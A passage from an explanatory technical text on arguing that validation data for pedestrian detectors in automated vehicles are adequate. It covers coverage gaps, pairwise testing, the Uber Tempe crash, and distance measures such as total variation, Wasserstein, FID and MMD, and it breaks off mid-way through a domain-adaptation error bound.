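They judged that JAAD clearly met only the requirements on the camera and its position. Even that is generous, because the camera requirement was meant to exclude differences between lenses, but the check covered only resolution. Elsewhere, the study notes that the videos come from consumer cameras, not the sensors usual in automated vehicles.

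The paper also reports results for a detector trained on JAAD. The detector's log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over settings that allow different numbers of false positives per image, was 29.0% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. For unobscured pedestrians, it was 8.0% at heights of 100 to 200 pixels and 46.8% at 50 to 75 pixels, so the detector was worst with the small figures that matter most for an early decision.

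Pedestrians at the required distance may be smaller still. With the 1,000-pixel focal length of the earlier example, a 1.70-metre adult 50 metres away is 34 pixels tall, and the evaluation would exclude that person. The same adult would be 50 pixels tall with a focal length of about 1,470 pixels. The published miss rates therefore do not show how the detector performs at the distance in its first requirement.

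The results for snow show how easy it is to read too much into a label. In snow, the miss rate for unobscured pedestrians of 50 to 75 pixels was 39.3%, lower than for the dataset as a whole, though snow probably does not help the detector. JAAD has snow on the ground but none falling, and the images come from five locations, with the vast majority of the videos from one of them. A developer who marks "snow" as covered because of these images has covered only a few snowy places.

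Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public dataset such as JAAD is not sufficient for their scenario. They suggest collecting more images in the UK and altering or generating others, for example by masking parts of pedestrians.

### When there are too many combinations

Filling the gaps one at a time would not be enough, because conditions interact. A detector may recognize people in fog and people in dark clothing, but miss a person in dark clothing in fog. The road-sign example from AMLAS already had 16,856 combinations, and every new attribute multiplies the total.

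Pairwise testing is a common compromise. Developers choose the test scenarios so that every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. Take four attributes with three values each. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 full combinations. The four attributes form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 in total. One scenario covers six of them, so at least nine scenarios are necessary. Nine are also enough:

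| Scenario | Weather | Clothing | Distance | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Light | 10 m | None |
| 2 | Dry | Dark | 30 m | Quarter |
| 3 | Dry | Patterned | 50 m | Half |
| 4 | Rain | Light | 30 m | Half |
| 5 | Rain | Dark | 50 m | None |
| 6 | Rain | Patterned | 10 m | Quarter |
| 7 | Fog | Light | 50 m | Quarter |
| 8 | Fog | Dark | 10 m | Half |
| 9 | Fog | Patterned | 30 m | None |

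A developer needs about 300 independent images with no misses to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in a scenario is below 1%. Testing nine scenarios therefore takes about 2,700 images, compared with 24,300 for all 81.

The drawback is that the nine scenarios contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. For example, fog occurs with dark clothing, and each occurs at 50 metres, but no scenario has all three, so a detector that fails only under that combination would pass.

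*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies of ordinary software in which testing combinations of two to four parameters could find more than 90% of failures. Neural networks may not behave the same way. In an example from *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), a detector found a pedestrian in white trousers near a white car but missed the car. When the testers substituted a different type of white car, leaving the pedestrian's clothing and position unchanged, the detector found the car but missed the pedestrian. A table that listed only pedestrian attributes would not record the change of car that led to this failure.

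Developers can also easily claim pairwise coverage without having it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that its developers tested in simulation. For one requirement, the developers list six attributes whose values can be combined in 2,430 ways, and report that 25 scenarios cover every pair of values. But the list includes six kinds of pedestrian and five crossing angles, which make 30 pairs, and a scenario with one pedestrian can cover only one of them. Unless the developers ruled out some pairs, 25 scenarios are too few.

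Some combinations, such as a child in fog at 50 metres, are hard to photograph because the team has to wait for the right conditions. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) describes inserting each combination into a written prompt and having an image generator produce the pictures. The developers then have to argue that the generated pictures are close enough to real ones.

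### Attributes nobody listed

Coverage is always measured against a list of attributes and their values, so a correct figure of 100% does not rule out that the list is incomplete. Suppose the developers of the nine scenarios later add a fifth attribute, reflective clothing, with the values "none", "jacket" and "strips on the limbs". The number of pairs rises from 54 to 90. If nobody in the existing images wears anything reflective, those images cover 66 of the 90 pairs. Pairwise coverage drops from 100% to 73%, although the images and the detector have not changed.

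SMIRK's scenarios, for example, have a single pedestrian each. Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *PCICF*, considered this unrepresentative of city junctions and built a larger catalogue. They defined four groupings of up to three people. Crossings from one side or the other give eight patterns, and crossings from both sides at once, with six different delays, give another 96. The catalogue covers every pattern its rules allow, but the crossings in JAAD include groups of up to 11 people. Gu and colleagues write that it is impossible to specify all combinations for pedestrians. They repeat an example from ISO 21448 in which a detection algorithm ignores a person on a skateboard who moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data.

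Real vehicles have had such omissions too. The Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was within its ODD. Uber allowed tests on mapped routes at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), day and night, in most weather. The woman was crossing a wide road at night, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This quote is from the factual part of the accident report. In its formal findings, the NTSB faulted Uber more broadly for not managing the risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify this pedestrian correctly and predict her path.

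Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it did not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

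The omission was narrower than the quoted sentence suggests. The NTSB also reports that the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Other failures also contributed to the death. The operator was looking down at her phone, and the NTSB found that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road.

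A more careful description could still have left out people crossing there if it was based on traffic rules and accident statistics. Signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing, and the crash records for the previous ten years listed no injured pedestrians. But the reservation also had a brick-paved area that looked like a path, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. When the city counted pedestrians on that stretch a few months after the crash, it recorded 66 in a day, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. The crossings study, published two years after the crash, openly makes a similar assumption about where people cross, for simplicity. A developer who reused its requirements for a real car would have to remove that assumption first.

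The second example is clothing. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars. Three cars from 2023 drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down under any lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one trial, so the task was possible with the technology of the time.

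In the standard IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version of that test. That rating was evidence about pedestrians in dark clothes, and it did not apply to pedestrians wearing clothes meant to make them more visible.

The results also show why specifying attributes one at a time is not enough. On low beams, the Honda did not brake for a dummy in white on an unlit road. It slowed by 95% on average with some street lighting, but by only 62% with twice as much. The Mazda braked harder for a reflective jacket than for black clothing on the unlit and dimly lit roads, but less hard on the brightest one. IIHS does not know why the reflective strips caused trouble. It measured braking by the whole car, so the results do not show whether the system missed the dummy or detected it and then did not brake.

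### Finding what is missing

Developers can learn about missing attributes from the detector's errors. In another study from 2020, which her thesis reprints, Gauerhof and three co-authors tested a JAAD-trained detector on eight videos from two kinds of location, an open plaza and a street. They marked a frame as wrong if it contained a missed pedestrian or a false positive. Then they looked through the long runs of wrong frames by hand and sorted the errors into ten categories.

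Three categories cover missed pedestrians, who were partly hidden, fully visible, or "camouflaged", meaning that they barely stood out from the background. Five cover false positives on statues, on trees, on posts and traffic lights, on miscellaneous objects, and on pedestrians the detector had already found. The last two point to problems with the labels. In one, a label is missing. In the other, the detector's box does not line up with the hand-drawn box, and in most of these cases the detector's box fitted the person better.

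In the plaza video with the most errors, recorded on a snowy day, most of the errors came from two camouflaged pedestrians, one at the entrance of a shopping centre and one near the car. Both had little contrast to their surroundings, but a developer with a list of weather conditions would have blamed the snow. Contrast depends on the pedestrian and the surroundings together, since a dark coat that is conspicuous against snow is hard to see in a dark doorway. A list with separate entries for clothing and weather can therefore miss it.

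Gauerhof et al. recommend more varied training images for the misses and false positives, and better labelling for the other two categories. They also point out that missing a distant person on the pavement may matter little, while missing the camouflaged person near the car could be fatal.

This method has no built-in stopping point. In the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021), Gauerhof describes a detector that mistakes trees for pedestrians. The developers add images of trees and retrain it, then find another wrong pattern and repeat the process. They can stop only if they have decided beforehand which errors are acceptable. Which errors are acceptable depends on what later components can correct. The method also works only on images the developers already have.

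Safety engineers can look beyond the images and question the requirements themselves. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement or assumption. Applying "no" to "images include pedestrians at night" prompts the experts to ask what happens if there are none. Applying "less" to an assumption that pedestrians stand out from the background prompts them to consider the camouflaged pedestrian, but only if they have written that assumption down. Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is laborious and relies on the experts' judgement.

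A third method, described in *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026), compares the defined ODD, which a dataset is supposed to cover, with the recorded ODD, which it does cover. Developers plan new recordings for whatever is missing and repeat the comparison until the coverage is adequate. Kroth and colleagues work on trucks and trams, for which roundabouts are difficult. By matching the position data of existing datasets with OpenStreetMap, a public map, they found four roundabouts in the widely used nuScenes dataset and ten in a truck dataset. There are 33 roundabouts that trucks can use within ten kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt, where they planned to record.

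Maps help less with pedestrians. Most datasets label people well, but nobody can look up in advance where someone with an umbrella will cross. Developers can plan for weather and light to some extent, but datasets rarely record them in detail. Kroth and colleagues suggest looking up past weather for the time and place of each recording. These figures come from weather models and may differ from the conditions around the vehicle, for example by missing fog in a single street.

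## Measuring how similar validation data are to the road

Kroth and colleagues compare a defined ODD with a recorded one and get a list of conditions that still need recordings. The 2018 safety case calls for an evaluation of similarity, and anyone judging whether a discrepancy is "sufficiently small" will want a number. Developers can compute one from each image's labels, its pixels, or the values a neural network produces internally when processing it.

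### Labelled attributes

To compare labels, a developer counts how often each value of an attribute, such as light, weather, distance or type of pedestrian, occurs in the validation data and in recordings from the road. A common summary of the differences is the total variation distance. With $p_k$ for the share of category $k$ on the road and $q_k$ for its share in the data, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

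Suppose that 70% of the validation images show daylight, 20% dusk and 10% night, while the shares on the road are 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points, and half their sum, the total variation distance, is 0.2. The developer would have to replace a fifth of the images to make the shares match. The distance also equals the largest difference in share for any group of categories, here the 20 points for daylight. It is 0 if all shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common.

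Checking attributes one at a time can miss a complete mismatch. Suppose that half the pedestrians wear dark clothes and half the encounters happen at night, both in the data and on the road. If everyone in dark clothes appears by day in the data but at night on the road, the distance is 0 for lighting, 0 for clothing, and 1 for the two together.

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares combinations of attributes. Its example has five attributes (weather, type of road, time of day, traffic and speed) with two values each, which makes 32 combinations but leaves few recordings for each one. With 100 independent road recordings and 32 equally common combinations, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.22 on average, even if the validation data match the road perfectly, so a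 measured distance of 0.2 would not be evidence of a mismatch.

The developers of SMIRK, the emergency braking system built in a simulator, published a simple comparison of this kind in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It lists the types of pedestrian in the dataset next to figures from a Swedish study of collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. The last row applies the formula above to these shares.

| Type of pedestrian | Swedish population | Accidents | Deadly accidents | SMIRK data |
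|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men, 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women, 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |
| *Distance from SMIRK data* | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.07 | |

The developers modelled the dataset on the deadly accidents and then raised the share of women to avoid a gender bias. The dataset is almost three times as far from all accidents as it is from the deadly ones. A developer who reports only the 0.07 has chosen deadly accidents as the reference, and the safety case should justify that choice.

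The SMIRK column describes the whole dataset, which contains eight digital human models in equal numbers. The developers kept three of them, a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker, for the final independent test. In those test images each type makes up a third, and the distance from the deadly accidents is 0.24. The images used for development contain no children, which makes the final test more demanding. But the 12.5% in the table stands for a single model of a boy, and the table does not show which part of the data he is in.

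Matching shares would not guarantee equal performance. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila extended CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to record every pedestrian's age, gender, skin colour and clothing. They trained five networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a class such as "road" or "pedestrian". Then they placed each of CARLA's 26 human models at the same spot, 12 metres ahead of the car.

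One pedestrian model scored about as well as a certain adult model, though it appeared much less often in the training images. A child model appeared as often as that adult but scored worse, perhaps because it is only about half as tall. The training images included no night scenes, and at night the results dropped for every model, with the IoU for children consistently below 5%. Gannamaneni and colleagues think it may be impossible to find and test all the attributes that matter.

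### When the size of a difference matters

The total variation distance treats any two categories as equally different. For a quantity such as distance from the car, this throws away information, because a dataset with pedestrians at 20 metres is a better substitute for one at 25 metres than for one at 100. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is also known as the earth mover's distance, since it is the least work needed to reshape one heap of earth into another, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. For a single quantity it is

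$$W_1(P,Q)=\int |F_P(t)-F_Q(t)|\,dt=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}|$$

$F_P(t)$ is the share of values in $P$ that are at most $t$. The second form applies to two samples of equal size. The developer sorts both samples, pairs their values in order, and averages the differences within the pairs.

Suppose three pedestrians in the validation data are at 10, 15 and 20 metres, and three on the road are at 20, 30 and 40 metres. The differences are 10, 15 and 20 metres, and the Wasserstein distance is their average, 15 metres. If the three on the road were at 20, 60 and 100 metres, the Wasserstein distance would be 45 metres. The total variation distance, with each value as its own category, is two thirds in both cases.

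The result is in the same unit as the attribute, which makes it easier to discuss than a unitless value such as 0.2. For attributes without a natural scale, such as types of clothing, someone first has to decide how far apart the categories are.

In *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, Hagn (2024) applies a version of the Wasserstein distance to where pedestrians appear in images. He divides the image into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and counts the pedestrian pixels in each cell. To compare two of these maps, he projects both onto a random line, computes the Wasserstein distance between the projections, and averages the distance over 1,000 random lines.

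In Cityscapes, a public dataset mainly from German cities, people cluster on the right because the car drives on the right and oncoming cars often hide people on the far side. However, matching these positions well does not guarantee good results. One stage of the synthetic dataset SynPeDS matched the Cityscapes positions less well than the previous stage, yet a network trained on it recognised real people better. Hagn attributes this to the larger number of different human models.

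### Pixels

Image statistics can be computed without labels. SMIRK's developers computed a colour histogram, which counts how often each intensity of red, green and blue occurs in the dataset. They use it as a reference for new images, so that a batch of night-time pictures, for example, would stand out. Comparing new images only with the existing dataset is reasonable for SMIRK, because it operates only in the simulator. The developers of a real car would also need a histogram of road recordings.

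A colour histogram contains very little information about pedestrians. A pedestrian 77 pixels tall and 30 pixels wide covers 0.6% of an image from SMIRK's camera, so replacing that pedestrian with a firefighter would hardly change the histogram.

Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, use a more sensitive statistic. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the same images as the segmentation network they want to watch over. The autoencoder should reconstruct familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar kinds badly. They measure the quality of each reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

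$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared pixel error}}$$

A PSNR of 28 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 10 of the 255 brightness levels, and 20 dB to about 25. The "domain mismatch" is the earth mover's distance between the PSNR histogram for the training images and the one for the new images.

They trained one pair of networks on 2,975 Cityscapes images and another on 7,000 images from Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a US dataset. They then compared the mismatch with the segmentation network's drop in mean IoU, the pixel-level IoU averaged over all classes.

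| Training images | New images | Domain mismatch | Loss in mean IoU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, held out | 1.31 dB | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD, held out | 8.29 dB | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 dB | 30.1 |
| BDD | BDD, held out | 0.51 dB | 4.8 |
| BDD | Cityscapes, held out | 0.74 dB | 9.9 |
| BDD | KITTI | 3.77 dB | 9.7 |

For the Cityscapes networks, a mismatch above 8 dB coincided with a severe loss. The mismatch is less useful for ranking datasets by loss, because KITTI has the largest mismatch in both halves of the table but not the largest loss in either.

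Löhdefink and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between mismatch and loss, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.6 for the Cityscapes networks and 0.8 for the BDD networks, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. But these coefficients include the comparison of each training set with itself, for which both mismatch and loss are zero by definition. Without that comparison, the coefficients fall to 0.33 and 0.67, each based on four comparisons.

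They propose limiting the acceptable mismatch to twice the value for held-out images from the same dataset. For the BDD networks, this limit is 1.02 dB. It would rule out KITTI and accept Cityscapes, although the segmentation network's performance dropped by almost exactly the same amount on both.

They also expected the earth mover's distance to be more dependable than comparing average PSNR values, but in all eight of their comparisons the distance equals the difference between the averages to within 0.01 dB. This happens when one histogram lies consistently to the left of the other, so that all the earth moves in one direction.

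The mismatch depends heavily on the direction of the comparison. It is 8.29 dB from Cityscapes to BDD but only 0.74 dB from BDD to Cityscapes, so a safety case that reports it has to state which images the autoencoder was trained on. PSNR averages over the whole image, so a few badly reconstructed pedestrians have little effect on it.

### A network's internal features

A network that classifies images first turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features. Images that look alike to the network have similar features, so a developer can compare two sets of images by comparing two clouds of points. One way is to fit a normal distribution to each cloud and compute the Fréchet distance between the two, usually in its squared form:

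$$d^2=\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q-2(\Sigma_p\Sigma_q)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$. The second compares the clouds' spread and orientation, which the covariance matrices $\Sigma_p$ and $\Sigma_q$ describe. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For averages of 3 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the result is 4 + 1 = 5.

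The best-known version is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses features from Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. These features aren't specific to pedestrians, and an FID of 60 doesn't translate directly into a number of missed people. Rare groups also barely affect the FID. One image of a firefighter among 100,000 images moves the average of the features by only a hundred-thousandth of the distance between that image's features and the average of the rest.

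The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not assume a normal distribution. It relies on a similarity function, or kernel, often

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. The squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two random road images, and $y$ and $y'$ are two random validation images. The developer adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity across the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. If each set forms a tight cluster and the two clusters are far apart, the value is close to 2. With enough images, this measure can reveal any difference in the distribution of the features, but detecting a difference in a very rare group would take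 a very large number of them. The developer also has to choose $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is much too large, all images count as similar, and if it is much too small, none do.

Features mix an image's content with its look. For example, the synthetic dataset Virtual KITTI copies five real KITTI sequences scene by scene. Because the streets and cars are in the same places, an ordinary feature distance can understate how artificial the copies look.

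Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, try to separate the two. They take features from an early layer of a network and record only which features tend to occur together, not where they occur in the image. They train a second network to condense this record to 64 numbers per image, so that real datasets group together and each synthetic one stays apart. They use these numbers to compute the MMD between the synthetic and real images.

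On test images, KITTI scored 0.085, the other real datasets, Cityscapes and nuScenes, scored 0.111 and 0.197, and Virtual KITTI scored 0.494. In a second comparison, the newer Virtual KITTI 2, which has better graphics, scored 0.402 against 0.480 for the original. The ranking is plausible, and Yao and colleagues gave the network no information about which version was better. But they trained it to distinguish these same datasets from real ones, so nuScenes, which was not used in training, is the fairer test. Because the measure is designed to ignore content, it could also give a good score to a dataset with no pedestrians.

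### The gap between simulated and real images

The question of similarity also arises for the simulated images that developers use to fill gaps in their data. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the simulation-to-reality gap as the difference between something in a simulation and its real counterpart. A separate term, "domain shift", refers to a difference between data distributions, typically between the training data and the data encountered in use. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats the gap in detection as a special case of domain shift and lists causes including object appearance, weather, sensor, background and scene composition.

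Detectors trained only on simulated data often do much worse on real data. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports this for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. Adding even a little real data to the training set made the traffic detectors much better.

Hagn measures the gap by its effect on a network's performance. He trains two segmentation networks of the same design, one on synthetic images and the other on Cityscapes, and runs both on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Each network gets a mean IoU for every image. The discrepancy is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of scores, and ranges from 0 to 100 points. To check that the scores depend on the training data and not on the random starting point, Hagn trained six networks on Cityscapes from different starting points. Their score distributions were almost identical.

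Hagn then used the metric to improve the synthetic images. Real photographs contain blur, noise, coloured fringes at edges and overexposed skies that rendered images lack. He estimated the strength of these effects from Cityscapes images and added them to the synthetic ones. An optimisation program then adjusted the settings to reduce the discrepancy further.

| Training images | Discrepancy | Mean IoU on Cityscapes | IoU for people |
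|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, unmodified | 32.67 | 40.37% | 51.27% |
| Synthetic, with estimated camera effects | 29.84 | 44.71% | 59.22% |
| Synthetic, with optimised camera effects | 26.48 | 47.63% | 59.74% |
| Cityscapes | – | 81.56% | 82.55% |

For people, nearly all of the improvement came from the first step. It is hard to tell what the optimisation contributed, because it barely changed most of the settings. The share of overexposed pixels went from 2.0% to 2.11%, and the noise stayed almost the same. The published value for the colour fringes drops from 0.08 to 0.008, which could be a real change or a misprint. Even with all the camera effects, the network was 23 points worse at recognising people than the one trained on real images, so most of the gap has other causes.

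Hagn also compared his metric with the FID on seven other datasets. After the optimisation, the discrepancy was smaller for all seven, but the FID was smaller for only four. The FID also rates the synthetic dataset Synscapes as closer to Cityscapes (43.87) than the real BDD images are (59.90), yet a network trained on BDD performs better on Cityscapes than one trained on Synscapes. Since Hagn builds his metric from performance, it is bound to agree with performance better than the FID does. The comparison is still a good reason not to use the FID alone in a safety case.

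Hagn's discrepancy also depends on which dataset the network was trained on, while the FID is the same in both directions. For a network trained on Mapillary Vistas, a varied collection of street images, and run on BDD, the discrepancy is 1.42. For a network trained on BDD and run on Mapillary Vistas, it is 10.36. The FID between the two datasets is 29.66.

His metric has two limitations as evidence of similarity. It requires labelled real images, so a developer cannot use it for conditions that nobody has photographed. It also shows how useful synthetic images are for *training*, whereas a safety case has to establish whether a *test* on synthetic images gives the same result as a test on the road. To find that out, a developer has to keep the network fixed and change the images.

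*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) sets up such a test with pairs of images. Virtual KITTI 2 repeats the path of the KITTI camera frame by frame, so each real image has a synthetic counterpart. The three fixed networks in the study compute the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, and none of them detects pedestrians. A developer could run a pedestrian detector on the same pairs and count the people it finds in only one image of each pair. But pairs exist only for scenes that someone has filmed, and developers often simulate a scene mainly because no footage of it exists.

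Another of Hagn's methods searches for individual real pedestrians who have no counterpart in the synthetic data. For each person, a program records the position and size in the image, the distance from the camera, the number of visible pixels, the degree of occlusion and the contrast with the background. It reduces these values to two dimensions, draws an outline around the synthetic pedestrians and counts the real ones outside it. With one setting for how tightly the outline follows the points, the count fell from 40 to 19 as developers added sequences to the VALERIE dataset. With a much tighter outline, it fell from 576 to 302, and with the loosest possible one, from 6 to 3. The count therefore depends on this setting, which Hagn recommends checking by eye. The method is useful because it gives the developer a list of specific people to examine, whom an average would hide.

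### The sample of reality also follows a description

All these methods compare the validation data with a sample of real traffic, but people chose the streets, hours, car and camera for that sample and decided what to label. If they worked from the developers' own description of the environment, the comparison can become what Poddey and colleagues call a misleading argument. For example, if neither dataset has a label for firefighters, a firefighter counts as an adult in both, and the total variation distance doesn't change. Image features don't depend on a list of labels, but they can't compensate if the route never passed a fire station and the sample contains no firefighters.

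Some definitions of representative data have this circularity. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes rules that the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is expected to adopt. Under these rules, data are representative if developers sampled them according to the distribution *prescribed* for the inputs, and statistical tests are expected to check how well each operating parameter fits that distribution. Data can pass such a test even if the prescribed distribution is wrong.

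The road-vehicle standard ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions a vehicle may meet. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare the data with the part of the target domain that lies inside the ODD. This suits a claim about driving within the ODD, but the resulting number does not cover conditions the vehicle meets outside the ODD.

They also point out that nobody knows the true shares on the road, and that earlier methods mostly treat a set of recordings as if it were the truth. They propose to start from assumed shares and give these the weight of a certain number of imaginary recordings. The estimate for each category is then

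$$\hat p_k=\frac{n_0\,a_k+r_k}{n_0+n}$$

where $a_k$ is the assumed share, $n_0$ the number of imaginary recordings, $r_k$ the number of real recordings in category $k$, and $n$ the number of real recordings in total. Because the right weight is debatable, they compute the distance for a range of weights and report an interval.

The lighting example shows that this method is useful but can understate the distance between the validation data and the road when recordings are few. Suppose a developer has 20 road recordings, of which 10 show daylight, 6 dusk and 4 night. The developer assumes that the road matches the specification's shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and gives this assumption a weight of between 2 and 20 recordings. The distance between the validation data and the estimated road is then between 0.10 and 0.18, whereas the recordings alone give 0.2. The distance is smaller because the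 assumption pulls the estimate towards the specification, which the comparison was meant to check. With 2,000 recordings in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to about 0.20, and the assumption barely matters. A developer with few recordings should therefore also try assumptions that contradict the specification, and report the upper end of the resulting interval.

Reference data that other people collected for other purposes are a better safeguard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite work that checks driving data against OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. These sources also miss things, as the accident records for the road in Tempe showed, but they are unlikely to miss the same things the developers do.

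Even a perfectly independent sample has to be very large to include rare groups. If one pedestrian in 100,000 is a firefighter in full gear, a team has to record about 300,000 randomly chosen pedestrians to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone also has to notice that the firefighter differs from the other pedestrians.

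## What a measured difference says about missed pedestrians

Suppose a developer has measured a total variation distance of 0.2 between the lighting in the validation images and the lighting on the road. For the safety case, the developer has to estimate how many more pedestrians the detector may miss because of this difference. The distance alone gives only a very loose estimate. Separate miss rates for day, dusk and night give a much tighter one, but only if "night" covers similar conditions in the data and on the road.

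### A bound from the distance alone

As before, $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the shares of condition $k$ in the validation data and on the road. If the detector misses a share $m_k$ of the pedestrians in that condition, the two overall miss rates are

$$M_{\text{val}}=\sum_k q_k m_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_{\text{road}}=\sum_k p_k m_k$$

The difference between them is $\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,m_k$. Conditions that are rarer on the road than in the data contribute nothing positive to this sum, so leaving them out can only make it larger. In the remaining conditions, no miss rate can exceed 1. The sum is therefore at most the total by which the remaining conditions are more common on the road, and this total equals the total variation distance:

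$$M_{\text{road}}\le M_{\text{val}}+D_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

An invented detector shows how loose this is.

| Light | Miss rate | Share of validation data | Share on the road | Road share ÷ validation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Dusk | 4% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Night | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2 |

The detector misses 2.5% of the pedestrians in the validation data and 3.7% on the road. The bound allows a miss rate of up to 22.5% on the road because it has to cover a detector that misses every pedestrian in the conditions that are more common on the road and none elsewhere. Such a detector could have a validation miss rate of 2.5% only if about a fifth of the encounters on the road took place in conditions that the validation data hardly contain.

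The last column of the table gives a tighter bound. No condition is more than twice as common on the road as in the data, so the road miss rate is at most twice the validation miss rate, or 5%. This bound fails if the data lack a condition, because the ratio is then infinite. The distance bound still works in that case, but it can look too reassuring. In the firefighter example, the distance bound rises by only 0.001 percentage points, even though the detector may miss every firefighter.

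The distance must be 0.001 or less to guarantee that the miss rate rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Showing this takes a lot of data, because even if the lighting in the validation data matched the road perfectly, about 300,000 independent road recordings would still give an average measured distance of 0.001 by chance.

The derivation assumes that the list of conditions covers every encounter, that the shares and miss rates are correct, and that the detector has the same miss rate in each condition on the road as in the data. A developer could avoid the last assumption by treating every possible image as its own condition, since a detector normally gives the same output for identical images, but two sets of photographs share practically no images, so the distance computed from them would be 1 even for two drives down the same street.

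### A bound that uses unlabelled images

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data, the source $S$, and then have to work on another, the target $T$. Here the source is the validation data and the target is the road. Their theory covers yes-or-no classification, such as whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian, so it fits a detector that draws boxes only approximately. Their first bound on the error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ of a classifier $h$ is

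$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d_1(S,T)+\min\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\}$$

The distance $d_1$ is twice the total variation distance, so for the lighting example this version allows 42.5%. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of course slides, gives a version that uses the total variation distance instead. The last term is how much the correct labels, $f_S$ and $f_T$, disagree for the same image. It is above zero if, for instance, one team of annotators counts people on scooters as pedestrians and the other does not.

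Ben-David and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this bound. Nobody can estimate $d_1$ accurately from finite samples without knowing more about the distributions, and it counts every difference between the two sets of images, including differences that don't affect the classifier. Their second bound replaces it with a narrower measure:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

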